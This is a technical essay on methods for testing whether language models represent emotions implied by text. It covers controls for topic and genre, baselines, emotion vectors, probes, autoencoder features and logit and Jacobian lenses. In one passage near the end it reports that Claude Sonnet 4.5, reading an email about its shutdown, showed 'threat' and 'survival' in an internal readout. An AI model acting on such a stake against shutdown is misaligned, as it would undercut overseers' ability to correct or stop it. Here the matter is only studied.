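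Keeman reports an effect size of 0.312 as a rank-biserial correlation, but it is an AUC, because it equals the test statistic, 11,500.5, divided by the 36,864 possible pairs of an emotional and a neutral text. It means that the emotional text got the more negative score in about 69 percent of pairs. The same calculation gives 73 percent for the third program, a neural network that takes context into account, so a list of words separated emotional from neutral scenes almost as well. Keeman's conclusion that methods based on emotion keywords cannot recover the emotion is fair for the emotion names but not for the rest of the vocabulary.

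VADER did not identify the right emotions, though. In six of the eight categories, its typical score had the wrong sign for the emotion or leaned negative where the emotion is roughly neutral. Amazement scored −0.45 and grief slightly above zero. The most likely explanation is that dramatic scenes contain dramatic words whether they end well or badly. Situational vocabulary can therefore indicate that something serious is happening, but not which emotion follows from it. A probe could separate these scenes from their neutrals using the same words. On the moderate scenes the AUC falls to about 0.58, so they are a harder test for a word detector.

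The second check used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links about 14,000 English words to Plutchik's eight emotions. The emotional scenes contained slightly fewer of its emotion words than the neutral ones (6.0 against 7.1 percent). Its categories also did not reliably distinguish the eight kinds of scene. The anger and trust categories differed weakly between them, but neither difference would remain significant after correcting for eight tests. The check is not fully independent, because Keeman had already audited the scenes with a list drawn partly from the same lexicon and rewritten the flagged passages. VADER had a similar role during the writing, so passing these two checks mainly shows that the editing worked.

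The third program is DistilRoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned to sort texts into seven emotion classes. It gave the emotional scenes an average probability of 0.44 of being emotional, against 0.29 for the moderate scenes and 0.24 for the neutral ones. But its top answer was the right emotion for only 5.2 percent of the emotional scenes, compared with 82.5 percent of the texts with emotion words. Keeman concludes that the classifier detects that a scene is emotional but not which emotion it implies.

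The 5.2 percent is weaker evidence than it seems because the classifier has only seven classes for eight target emotions. Keeman doesn't list the classes or say how the emotions were mapped to them. The public version of the classifier has anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral. Rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement and ecstasy each have an obvious counterpart, but admiration and vigilance don't. If those two always counted as wrong, the best possible score would be 75 percent. The classifier scored 82.5 percent on the control texts, which had ten examples per emotion, so some answers for admiration or vigilance must have counted as right. Without the mapping, nobody can tell how a different mapping would have changed the 5.2 percent.

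The neutral class is also a problem. If "emotional" means any class except neutral, the classifier gave neutral an average probability of 0.56 on the emotional scenes, and neutral was probably its top answer for many of them. Each neutral answer counts as an error, even if the correct emotion came second. This would also explain why the result was well below the 14.3 percent expected by chance. Keeman reports that much of the remaining probability went to disgust, but a classifier that always answered "disgust" would still reach 12.5 percent by getting the 24 loathing scenes right. A fairer test would drop neutral, keep only the six emotions with a clear counterpart, and see which of those classes scored highest.

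Even if the classifier failed a fair test, that would be weak evidence that other methods would fail too. The classifier was trained on Reddit comments, which are usually shorter and more direct than these scenes, and it was not retrained on similar texts. Barenholtz fitted averaged word vectors to stories written under a similar ban on naming the emotion, and these identified the emotion well above chance.

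Keeman points out other weaknesses. Loathing scenes may reveal the emotion through dehumanising language, for example when someone calls a child a "scheduling problem". Scenes of admiration and amazement may be more interesting than their neutral versions. One person wrote all 192 scenes, so they share that person's habits. A replication by several clinicians is planned.

### Stories written by a model

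Deriving an emotion vector by averaging can take thousands of scenes, while one psychologist can write a few hundred. To derive such vectors, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write twelve stories for every pairing of 171 emotions with 100 topics, 205,200 in all. Because every emotion is paired with every topic, no topic is tied to a single emotion. The topics include a delayed flight, a neighbour's fence and an employee who has to train a replacement.

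The prompt forbids the emotion word and "any direct synonyms", in capitals. The writer may convey the emotion only through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. This is looser than Keeman's rules, because it allows thoughts and sensations and bans only the words for the target emotion. In the sample stories that the team published, the difference shows:

- A sad story mentions a girl's "devastated face".
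- A nervous story has a character speak in an "exasperated" way.
- A desperate story describes fear on another person's face.
- An angry narrator's vision "keeps going red", which is close to the set phrase "seeing red".

Stories can also give away an emotion more subtly, through stock body language. In two of the five published nervous stories, someone wipes sweaty palms on a pair of jeans, and the same gesture appears in one of the desperate stories. If this pattern holds across the whole collection, "palms" and "jeans" could help a word detector find nervousness. Trembling or shaking hands would help less, because they also appear in the angry, sad, loving and afraid stories. The team read a random sample of ten stories for thirty of the emotions to confirm that the intended emotion was there. That is only a small fraction of the stories, and checking for an emotion won't necessarily catch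 clichés.

Smaller models break the ban on naming the emotion far more often. Barenholtz used stories from an independent replication, in which the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given the same prompt for twelve emotions and 100 topics. The replication discarded 493 of the 1,300 generated texts, which included neutral dialogues, almost all for naming an emotion. It kept 709 stories, about 59 percent of the 1,200 needed for one per emotion and topic, with between 41 and 91 for each emotion. So the ban affects some emotions more than others, and those that are hard to convey without their names have fewer stories and perhaps unusual ones. A tester can generate replacements until every emotion has a story on every topic.

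Filtering also leaves in the words that usually surround the emotion word. Barenholtz gives the example of a published story for "desperate", about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The story never uses the word "desperate", but it is full of words that often appear near it.

When a model writes the stories used to test it, the stories are not independent of the model. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their stories reflect what the model itself associates with each emotion. Such stories are acceptable for finding a direction, but the direction then needs testing on texts by someone else, such as the twelve messages. Hong's Llama also wrote its own 205,200 stories. Using several writers is a partial remedy. In *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for two open models using two model-generated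 collections, so researchers can check whether a result depends on who wrote the texts.

### Asking people what the texts imply

Word lists can show that a text doesn't name an emotion, but only readers can confirm that it implies one. If a writer labels a scene as frustration but most readers find it sad, the label is wrong, and a probe that classifies the scene as sad is correct.

To check that each text implies the intended emotion, a tester shows it without its label to several people and asks what the character is probably feeling. They choose from all the emotions in the test plus "no particular emotion", and rate how strong the emotion is. The tester keeps the texts for which most readers choose the labeled emotion, and reports how many failed. The question has to be about the character, because a reader may feel pity for someone who is afraid. The readers' rate of agreement with the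 labels is also a realistic target for the model, which can hardly be expected to exceed it.

Psychologists routinely ask readers which emotion a scene conveys. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman cites validated scenes of anger, grief and fear for which over 80 percent of readers chose the intended emotion. AIPsy-Affect reports no such ratings. Its labels and its division into peak and moderate scenes rest on the author's judgement, supported by the three programs. Sofroniew and colleagues mention no reader ratings for the twelve messages, which they say are designed to "roughly evoke" the target emotions. Hong reports none for the reproduction.

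Some studies use a model as the judge. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) used ChatGPT to construct prompts for six emotions and then to score how strongly another model's output expressed them. A model judge can screen thousands of stories for obvious failures at low cost. But if the writer and the judge share a stereotype of fear, such as sweaty palms, the judge will approve the cliché that the tester was trying to remove. A tester could estimate how often the judge is wrong by having people rate a random sample of just a few hundred texts.

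## Controlling for topic with neutral prompts

Topic can still confound the test even if readers agree that every threat text implies fear. If the threat texts are all about burglary or illness and the neutral ones are about gardening, a program that counts words like "lock" and "scan" can tell them apart. If the neutral texts are instead about fitting a lock and booking a routine scan, the program's AUC falls to about 0.5.

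Researchers use four controls against this confound and similar ones. The table gives an example of each to compare with this invented message from a tenant: "My landlord taped a notice to my door this morning. The three of us have to be out by Friday, and the shelter is full."

| Control | Example | What it rules out | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral informational prompt | "What notice must a landlord give before ending a tenancy?" | A detector for housing words | Genre, grammatical person, length |
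| Matched neutral | "My landlord taped a notice to my door this morning. The three of us have to sign the lease again by Friday, and the rent is the same." | A detector for these people, objects and setting | The words for what happened |
| Emotionless narrative | A detailed description of a machine cutting a door key | A detector for vivid writing | Whether people and their affairs appear at all |
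| Topic crossing | Texts about a landlord's notice for every emotion in the test | A link between one topic and one emotion | Events that writers add to suit the emotion |

### Questions on the same topic

The easiest control to write is a factual question or statement on the same topic in which nobody has anything at stake. A detector for housing words should respond to a question containing "landlord", "notice" and "tenancy" much as it does to the tenant's message.

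But the two texts also differ in ways that have nothing to do with topic or threat. The message is a personal account in two sentences, and the question is a single impersonal one. To find out how much that matters, the tester can add a calm personal statement, such as the matched neutral in the table. Suppose the cosines with a "threat" vector come out as follows:

- 0.30 for the tenant's message
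- 0.18 for the informational question
- 0.21 for the calm personal statement

The message scores 0.12 higher than the question. The housing topic can't explain that difference, but the change from an impersonal question to a personal account might explain part of it. The calm statement scores 0.03 higher than the question, and since neither describes a threat, 0.03 is an estimate of the effect of the personal form. The message scores 0.09 higher than the calm statement. Both are personal accounts of about the same length, with the same landlord, door and Friday, so 0.09 is the best estimate of the threat's effect, which a comparison with the question alone would have overstated by a third.

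This arithmetic assumes that the effects of topic, form and emotion on a cosine add up, which is only roughly true. Three texts also prove very little, so the tester should repeat the comparison on dozens of topics and check that the message scores higher than the calm statement on most of them.

If a question about planting tulip bulbs scores 0.11, then 0.07 of the housing question's 0.18 comes from its topic. Some of that may be word association. But people often ask about notice periods because they have just received notice, and losing a home would be bad for nearly anyone. If the model takes this into account, it represents a faint but real threat, and subtracting the housing question's score removes that along with the word association. On a charged topic, the difference between the emotional prompt and the informational one may therefore understate what the model represents. More detached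 wording, such as "Which countries require landlords to give written notice?", reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Part of a model's apparent response to emotion can come from the form of the text. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models, counting grief and humiliation as pain along with injury. Conversations in which the user mistreats the model averaged +0.43 standard deviations on this direction, while everyday ones, such as casual chat and factual questions, averaged −0.35. Because the hostile messages address the model as "you", the researchers also wrote 60 kind messages that do the same. These averaged −0.03, which is 0.32 above the everyday conversations. About 40 percent of the 0.78 gap between hostile and everyday conversations therefore appeared without any harm. This part may come from the word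 "you" or from the model being the subject of the message. If the researchers had compared the hostile messages only with factual questions, they would have counted it as pain.

Genre can also make neutral texts look like a category of their own. Camporese's blog post *Emotion Geometry in LLMs*, about the open model Qwen3-8B, used 120 prompts, 24 of them neutral. The full set included first-person statements, short narratives and factual set-ups. By layer 16 the neutral prompts formed a separate cluster, and Camporese suggests that the model represents neutrality as an active state and not just as an absence of emotion. But the post doesn't say how many of the neutral prompts were of each type. If most of them were factual, genre could produce the same cluster.

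### Matched neutrals

In AIPsy-Affect, Keeman wrote a matched neutral version of each of the 192 main scenes. In the neutral version of the college-fund scene, the man has sorted the papers on a table instead of throwing them on the floor. The balance has grown four percent in a quarter, and six automatic deposits replace the six withdrawals. His brother co-signed the account and met him for dinner that week. The man reaches for his phone to check the fund online, then adds the figures to a spreadsheet. The two versions are 82 and 81 words long.

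A detector for money, brothers or phones would respond to both versions. Keeman goes too far in arguing that emotion is the only systematic difference between them, and that any representation that distinguishes them must therefore in principle be tracking emotion. A writer can't change what happened without changing words, and some of those changes may recur from pair to pair. In this pair, throwing becomes sorting, zero becomes growth, and the neutral version gains an online portal and a spreadsheet. If Keeman often made scenes mundane by adding paperwork, a probe could learn to recognise paperwork. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman describes the neutral scenes of the earlier, smaller collection as "comparatively flat, procedural descriptions", and the later collection includes those scenes.

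A tester can estimate how much rewriting alone changes the activations. *TEMPER* (2026), a study of how emotional framing affects mathematical reasoning, compared four versions of 900 problems: the original, an emotional one, a neutralized one and a wordier paraphrase. In four models, the neutralized version and the paraphrase moved the average activation in the final layer a quarter to a third as far from the original as the emotional version did. For emotional scenes, a tester could similarly write two neutral versions of each and measure the distance between their activations.

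*Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) instead matches prompts by scenario. Its dataset has 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, and excludes explicit emotion words. Since the scenario stays the same, only the outcome can explain a difference, and the neutral outcome is a control for the other two. But the outcomes have already happened, so most of the negative ones presumably belong to the general negative group. Testing for threat with this format would require adding a version that stops while the harm is still only possible.

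A neutral prompt can also keep the alarming event but remove the reaction to it. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote sentences that describe an injury and state that the person feels no pain. In every model, these scored below the painful sentences on the pain direction but above all the other controls, so the direction still detects injury to some extent. An equivalent for threat would be a break-in on a film set where everyone knows the burglar is an actor. This works better than adding that the victim "wasn't afraid", which would name the emotion.

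### Vivid scenes without emotion

Emotional scenes are often more vivid than neutral ones, so a probe that separates them may be detecting vivid writing. AIPsy-Affect includes 48 narratives that match the emotional scenes in length, sentence complexity and descriptive detail but have no human stakes. Their subjects include a lathe machining brass, a vessel in coastal waters and textile manufacturing. If a probe scores these narratives as high as the emotional scenes, it is detecting descriptive detail rather than emotion.

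These narratives also help to control for vocabulary. VADER, which scores words as positive or negative, rated them more negative than the matched neutrals in about 68 percent of pairs, and the same calculation gave 69 percent for the emotional scenes. The narratives scored this way because they use words like "error" and "block" in a technical sense. A probe that relied on such words would score the lathe narrative about as high as the scene about the stolen college fund.

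*Whether, Not Which* reports probe results for an earlier set of 24 narratives, while AIPsy-Affect reports none for the 48. The 24 narratives cover subjects such as watchmaking, tidal flats and a morning market, and average 104.5 words, compared with 115.8 for the emotional scenes. Keeman trained a probe on layer 10 of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, using 96 emotional and 96 neutral scenes, and applied it to the narratives without further training. The probe classified none of them as emotional. It gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional, compared with 0.999 for the emotional scenes.

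The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because the probe was trained on those same scenes. But similar probes did very well on held-out scenes, so the figure would probably stay high if this probe were tested on new ones. The 0.04 comes from texts that were new to the probe, and it makes vividness an unlikely explanation.

This control doesn't rule out that the probe detects something else the neutral narratives lack. Keeman kept out interpersonal dynamics, moral weight, urgency and physical danger, so a detector for people in conflict would also give low scores. The probe may also have learned to treat procedures, such as watchmaking, as neutral if the neutral training scenes were procedural. The scores fit this explanation, since descriptions of routine processes averaged 0.003 and natural landscapes 0.113. But the evidence is thin because there are only six landscapes, and a single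 text about a salt flat, at 0.34, accounts for half of their average. A harder control would vividly describe people dealing with something unimportant, such as two friends rearranging a bookshelf.

The narratives' average score also fell with depth, from 0.32 at layer 0, where some scored above 0.5, to below 0.17 by layer 7. Keeman concludes that the early scores reflect vocabulary and that later layers correct for it. But the probe reads the same closing colon after every text, so some context must already have reached that token. The early scores therefore can't come from word embeddings alone, contrary to Keeman's suggestion.

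### Every emotion with every topic

The three controls so far compare emotional texts with neutral ones. To tell one emotion from another, a tester also has to prevent each emotion from having its own topics. The solution is to write texts for every combination of emotion and topic. For emotion e and topic t, the average activation can then be split into four parts:

h(e, t) = m + E(e) + T(t) + I(e, t)

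Here m is the overall average, E is what the emotion contributes, T is what the topic contributes, and I is what is specific to that combination of emotion and topic. If the researcher averages over the same topics for every emotion, the average of T is the same each time, and subtracting the overall average cancels it.

Topic effects cancel only if every emotion has stories on every topic. Suppose the topics are burglary and a delayed flight, and burglary alone raises a threat reading by 0.2. With stories on both topics, the average readings for "afraid" and "calm" each rise by 0.1, so the difference between them is unaffected. If the calm burglary story is missing, only the "afraid" average rises, which looks like a difference in emotion. The replication corpus that kept only 709 of 1,200 stories has gaps like this. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights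 Model* has twelve stories for each of its 17,100 combinations of emotion and topic. It also uses five neutral dialogues on each of the 100 topics to clean the vectors. Because these are conversations and the emotional texts are fiction, comparing the two directly would mix emotion with genre.

Crossing also lets the tester derive the vectors from some topics and score texts on the rest. For example, Barenholtz held out 25 of the 100 topics in the replication corpus, the same ones for every emotion. A detector that had learned to associate burglary with fear could not use that association to score a held-out story about a neighbour's fence.

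Neither step controls what the writer adds to the topic. A writer asked for a fearful story about a delayed flight may invent a storm or footsteps in an empty terminal, and the footsteps may return in the fearful story about the fence. Anything the fearful stories share across topics becomes part of E("afraid"), whether the concept of fear or a habit of writing about footsteps. Testing on held-out topics doesn't expose this, because the new stories contain footsteps too. Barenholtz makes the same point about shared vocabulary. The averaged word vectors mentioned earlier identified emotions on held-out topics. A stricter test holds out kinds of event, for example by training on threats from intruders and testing on threats from illness or debt.

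The six areas of life in AIPsy-Affect come closer to this. Keeman chose six instead of three to make emotions easier to tell from topics. Crossing emotions with topics is mostly what separates them, but more areas help because a quirk shared by two or three topics is less likely to extend to six. With six areas, a tester can also train on five and hold out the last, while three areas would leave only two for training.

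Topic and emotion are not fully crossed for pleasant emotions. Financial betrayal can produce rage at a theft, grief over a lost inheritance or terror for a child's future. But the scenes for the four emotions that Keeman treats as positive reverse the outcome, so they no longer involve a betrayal even though they have the same topic label. A probe that separates ecstasy from rage on this topic may only be detecting whether anyone was betrayed.

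In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman tested whether emotion outweighs topic. If a model represents grief, its representations of grief scenes on different topics should be more alike than its representations of grief and rage scenes on related topics. Keeman ran this test on eight emotions in six models, and none of the 48 results remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The tests had only a 20 to 40 percent chance of detecting gaps of the size usually observed, so the negative results are little evidence that emotion doesn't outweigh topic. Grief had uncorrected p-values of 0.006 in Llama 3 8B Instruct and 0.004 in the base version of Gemma 2 9B. Chance alone would produce an average of about 0.5 p-values below 0.01 in 48 tests, so these two results are a weak hint that those models group grief across topics.

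Keeman estimated that an adequate test would need twelve scenes for each combination of emotion and topic instead of four, or 36 per emotion with three topics. AIPsy-Affect has six topics but still has four scenes per combination, or 24 per emotion.

The question that follows a text can also change how much the text's topic affects the model's activations. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave models 1,920 emotional stories and asked about either the topic of the text or the emotion it expressed. Across their models and datasets, the activations at the end of the prompt were organised more by whichever attribute the question asked about. Both Keeman and Tak et al. asked the model to name the emotion, which probably made emotion more prominent than in ordinary reading. A tester should put the same wording around emotional and neutral texts, and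 also record activations with no question.

### Choosing a baseline

An emotion vector is a difference between averages, so it depends on what the researcher subtracts. Subtracting the average of neutral texts leaves everything that emotional texts share, including the fact that something important is happening. Subtracting the average of all emotions removes most of these shared features. Jeong subtracts the average of 21 categories, only one of which is neutral. The resulting "afraid" vector shows how fear differs from other emotions, so it isn't designed to separate frightening texts from neutral ones.

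*The Pain Axis* shows how much this choice can change a conclusion. Tagliabue and colleagues wrote 200 sentences, twenty in each of ten categories. Five categories describe kinds of pain, and the other five are controls: fear, negative emotion (mainly anger and disgust), things going badly in the world, harmless bodily sensations, and neutral statements such as "The train enters the station." They subtracted the pooled average of all five controls to get the pain direction, but only the neutral sentences to get the fear direction.

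The pooled average includes the fear sentences, so subtracting it removes some of what pain and fear have in common. In a simplified example, the averages lie on a plane, with unpleasantness on the first axis and something specific to pain on the second. Neutral statements and bodily sensations are at (0, 0), the three unpleasant controls, including fear, are at (4, 0), and pain is at (4, 3). Measured from the neutral point, pain and fear have a cosine of 0.8. Measured from the pooled average of the five controls, which is (2.4, 0), pain becomes (1.6, 3), and its cosine with the same fear direction falls to 0.47, although the sentences and the model are unchanged.

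In the second version of the paper, from September 2026, Tagliabue and colleagues point out this dependence and report the cosines for three choices of baseline. The last column compares the pain direction with a second pain direction they built from more rigidly worded sentences.

| What they subtracted | Pain and fear | Pain and negative emotion | The two pain directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled controls for pain, neutral sentences for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
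| Neutral sentences for all | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Pooled controls for all | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.80 |

The first row averages all 25 models. The others cover 23, because the activations of the two Gemma 3 27B models contained invalid values.

With neutral sentences as the common baseline, pain and fear overlap substantially, and pain is even closer to negative emotion (0.77) than fear is (0.66). The pooled baseline gives a cosine of only 0.12 between pain and fear, but it already subtracts fear, so the low value is weak evidence that these models keep the two apart. Both baselines are legitimate. The neutral one shows what painful and frightening sentences share when compared with ordinary ones, while the pooled one shows what painful sentences have that other unpleasant sentences lack. Barenholtz found the same dependence on the baseline in fixed word vectors, so it isn't peculiar to language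 models.

A tester can also build directions for topics and check whether an emotion vector resembles them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) did this for the ocean, bread and music, using neutral sentence templates that differ only in the topic. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions had cosines of at most 0.03 with the pain direction, compared with 0.24 for joy and 0.16 for anger. Joy is pleasant, so it may overlap with pain because both are intense, which would fit calm's cosine of 0.00. If the pain direction follows the original recipe, its overlap with anger may be low because the recipe subtracts angry sentences. The low values for bread and music are reassuring but unsurprising, since neither topic has much to do with pain. Burglary and illness would be much harder tests for a threat vector.

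Building the threat vector by subtracting frustration texts partly guarantees a low cosine between the threat and frustration vectors. It is better to build both vectors against the same neutral texts and report their cosine first. The tester can then subtract what the vectors share and check whether the remainder still separates Ana's closing gate from her stopped train.

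## Reading emotion concepts from activations

Once the texts are written, the tester runs the model on them and converts thousands of activation values per token into one reading per emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues did this with averaging, subtraction and one cleaning step, and several later studies have adapted their method.

### Anthropic's recipe

The recipe starts from the 205,200 stories about 171 emotions described earlier. It has five steps:

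1. Run the model on a story of n tokens and average the residual stream at layer l from the 50th token on: s = [h(50, l) + … + h(n, l)] / (n − 49).
2. Average s over the 1,200 stories for each emotion e. Call the result u(e).
3. Subtract the mean over all emotions: v(e) = u(e) − [u(1) + … + u(171)] / 171.
4. Run the model on emotionally neutral dialogues and find their top principal components, p(1) to p(K), enough of them to explain 50 percent of the variance. Remove these from each vector: w(e) = v(e) − [v(e) · p(1)] p(1) − … − [v(e) · p(K)] p(K).
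5. Run the model on a new prompt, take its activation x about two thirds of the way through the layers, and compute cos(x, w(e)) for each emotion.

Step 1 skips the first 50 tokens of each story because the emotion may not be apparent yet. That is about 40 English words, a large part of a story that may have only 100 words. Averaging over the remaining tokens reduces the effect of any single word, but it also includes sentences that have little to do with the emotion. Step 2 averages out the topics, and step 3 removes what all the stories share, such as being short pieces of fiction.

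Principal components are the directions along which a set of activations varies most, ordered by how much of the variation each explains. Each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The neutral dialogues in step 4 include programming tasks, factual questions and practical advice, and are written to a prompt that excludes even pleasantries, so they should differ from one another in ways unrelated to emotion. If an emotion vector overlaps with one of their main directions, the overlap probably comes from incidental features of the stories, and step 4 removes it. The 50 percent threshold is a compromise, because removing every component could also remove directions that emotional texts use.

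Sofroniew and colleagues report that the projection in step 4 made readings fluctuate less from token to token, but that the qualitative findings held without it. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* applied the same method to Gemma 2 27B, where the projection removed only 18 percent of the variance in the vectors.

The projection can't remove everything unrelated to emotion, because it deletes only directions along which the neutral dialogues differ from one another. If nervous characters in the stories keep wiping their palms on their jeans, and no neutral dialogue mentions palms or jeans, that habit stays in the "nervous" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues checked where each vector was active in its own training stories. The strongest readings were mostly on the parts that conveyed the emotion, though the researchers expect some confounds from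 the stories to remain.

### A worked example in two dimensions

In this invented example, each activation has only two numbers, the first roughly for pleasantness and the second for danger ahead. The grand mean of the four groups is (0, 1). A new prompt has the activation (−1, 2.5), and subtracting the grand mean gives (−1, 1.5).

| Group | Average activation | After subtracting the grand mean | Cosine with the new prompt |
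|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | (−1, 3) | (−1, 2) | 0.99 |
| General negative | (−1, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.55 |
| Frustration | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | −0.20 |
| Positive | (3, 0) | (3, −1) | −0.79 |

For threat, the dot product is (−1)(−1) + (1.5)(2) = 4. The lengths are 1.80 and 2.24, so the cosine is 4/4.03, or 0.99. The prompt also has a fairly high cosine with the general negative group because both are unpleasant. Frustration is just as unpleasant, but its cosine with the prompt is slightly negative because it's below average on danger and the prompt is above average.

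Without the subtraction, the cosines would be almost 1.00 for threat and 0.92 for general negative, so the two would be much harder to tell apart. Real activations share a much larger common component than these do. Suppose every activation also has a third number, 20, whatever the text is about. Subtracting the grand mean removes the 20 from the group vectors. But if the tester forgets to subtract the mean from the new prompt's activation too, its cosine with threat falls from 0.99 to 0.13, though the order of the four groups stays the same. Sofroniew and colleagues don't mention subtracting a mean from new activations. If they didn't do it, that may be one reason their published cosines are so small.

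Cosines can also make a neutral prompt look emotional. A prompt at (0.1, 1.1) is almost at the grand mean, yet its cosine with the positive group is 0.45, because the cosine ignores how far the prompt is from the mean. The dot product does depend on this distance. It is 0.2 for this prompt with the positive group, compared with 4 for the threatening prompt with the threat group. Both measures are worth reporting.

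The projection can also remove information about emotion. If the neutral dialogues vary mainly in pleasantness, step 4 sets the first number to zero. Positive and frustration then both become (0, −1), and no reading can separate them. A tester should therefore compare results with and without the projection, as Sofroniew and colleagues did.

### Trained probes

The recipe only takes averages, so any separation between emotions is a by-product. Training a probe, by contrast, adjusts its directions to separate the labelled texts as well as possible. Researchers who use a trained probe assume that whatever best separates the training texts will also separate new ones.

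This can go wrong even when the emotion is clearly present. In another invented example, threat and frustration stories differ on average by 2 along an emotion direction, where individual stories have a standard deviation of 2. They also differ by 0.2 along a direction for some quirk of punctuation, where the standard deviation is only 0.05. The difference between the averages is (2, 0.2), which points almost entirely along the emotion direction. But if the two directions vary independently, the best linear probe divides each difference by the variance along that direction. It gives the emotion a weight of 2/4 = 0.5 and the quirk a weight of 0.2/0.0025 = 80. The probe will do very well on held-out stories by the same writer but may fail completely on anyone else's texts. Penalising large weights during training reduces the problem.

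Something like this may have happened to the probe that Sofroniew and colleagues trained to find a lasting emotional state. It was right slightly more often when speakers hid their emotion than when they expressed it naturally (76 percent versus 71 percent), which would be odd if it were detecting emotion.

Probes still have an advantage for similar emotions. If the activations for "exasperated" and "annoyed" differ only slightly but consistently along one direction, a probe can find that direction, while the difference between their average activations may be mostly noise. But the tester then needs to check the probe on held-out texts from another source.

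### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f(1) d(1) + f(2) d(2) + … + f(m) d(m)

Here b is a constant, the d's are the directions, and almost all of the f's are zero for any one activation. Researchers call each direction a feature and name it after the texts in which it is most active. Finding features doesn't require emotion labels, so the method can find distinctions the tester didn't list. Researchers who use it assume that the model's concepts correspond to single directions, that the dictionary contains the directions for emotion concepts, and that the names describe the features correctly.

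*From Syntax to Emotion* (Shu, Singh and ElSherief, 2026) used public autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models were given 9,870 texts whose writers had labelled their own emotion, each followed by a request to complete the phrase "the emotion implied is". For each of Ekman's six emotions, Shu and colleagues kept the 5 percent of features with the highest average activation at the last token. GPT-4o-mini then sorted the topics of these features into syntax, concepts and emotion. In all three models, syntax features appeared in the earliest layers, followed by concept features and then emotion features. They conclude that probes that succeed in the middle layers, as in the study by Tak and colleagues, are probably detecting concepts that go with emotions, and that more direct emotion features appear in later layers.

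If this is right, a mid-layer probe for fear might be detecting only things associated with fear, such as burglars and hospitals. But the conclusion depends on how GPT-4o-mini sorted the topics. The emotion category covered direct expressions of emotion, affective language and explicit emotion terms, while situations and events counted as concepts. A feature that responds whenever someone is wronged could well be part of a model's concept of anger, but under these definitions it would probably count as a concept rather than emotion. The model also has to name an emotion at the last token, so features for emotion words should become active there in late layers simply because the model is about to produce one.

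The study also shows that a dictionary may cover emotions unevenly. In Gemma 2 2B, anger and joy each had more features with a sizeable effect on the model's answer, while disgust had only two that were specific to it. A tester relying on these features would get a weak reading for disgust. That could mean the model represents disgust poorly, or spreads it over many features that each fall below the threshold.

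Researchers can also introduce the keyword confound when they choose features. In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) covered 26 emotion categories in English and Chinese. For "joy", they took up to ten associated words, such as "joyful" and "joyous", and collected every feature that any of these words activated. The English set for Gemma 2 9B has 8,249 features, about half of the autoencoder's dictionary of 16,000. So many features can't all be specific to emotion, and the method selected them because they respond to emotion words. The set may be useful for predicting how people rate words, which Wu and colleagues also used it for, but it would be a poor choice for implied-emotion prompts unless the tester first checked which features also respond to scenes.

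### Reading activations as words

A model already has a way to turn activations into words. After the last layer, it rescales the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same steps to an activation x from an earlier layer:

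p = softmax(W · norm(x))

The logit lens needs no training texts, but it assumes that earlier layers represent meanings with the same directions as the last layer, which is often false. Its output is mostly uninterpretable in early layers. In the last layers, it shows the model's prediction for the next token, which may be a word like "the" that has nothing to do with emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix to their emotion vectors, rather than to activations, to see which tokens each vector makes more likely. For "sad", the top five include "grief", "tears" and "lonely", and for "desperate" they include "urgent" and "bankrupt". This is good evidence that the vectors have the right general meaning, because the stories used to derive them were not supposed to contain the emotion words. The tokens that the vectors make least likely fit less well. For "angry", they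 include "postpon" and "bash", which have no clear connection with the opposite of anger. On Gemma 2 27B, the readout was noisier than on Claude and mixed more languages.

The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for changes between layers. A Jacobian is a table that gives, for each number at layer l, how much each number at the final layer changes when that number changes slightly. The researchers computed it for each token t and every token t′ from t onwards, then averaged the results over positions and over a thousand varied prompts:

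J(l) = average of ∂h(t′, final) / ∂h(t, l)

p = softmax(W · norm(J(l) x))

The logit lens is the special case in which J(l) leaves x unchanged. Because the average includes later tokens, the Jacobian lens shows which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to output next or later. Averaging over many prompts also separates a general tendency to use the word "fear" from its use in one particular sentence.

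The lens can pick up assessments that do not appear in the text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research for general readers, describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 reading an email announcing that it would be shut down. Before Claude had written anything, the top words in the readout included "threat" and "survival".

The lens assumes that one average table per layer fairly approximates everything the later layers do. Its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they switch to the next token. In its basic form, it also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token. Most importantly for testing emotion concepts, it can miss things the model represents and uses. The directions the lens picks out account for less than a tenth of the activity in Claude. When the researchers removed the most active of these directions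 at every token, Claude still classified sentiment about as well as before. The model may therefore still represent an emotion when no emotion word appears in a readout.

### Scoring a group of emotions with a word list

Readouts in words suit the four groups of emotions because each group can have its own word list. A threat list might contain "fear", "panic" and "worry", and a frustration list might contain "annoyed", "frustrated" and "impatient". The tester doesn't need thousands of stories, and near-synonyms are no longer a problem because "fear" and "panic" count towards the same score.

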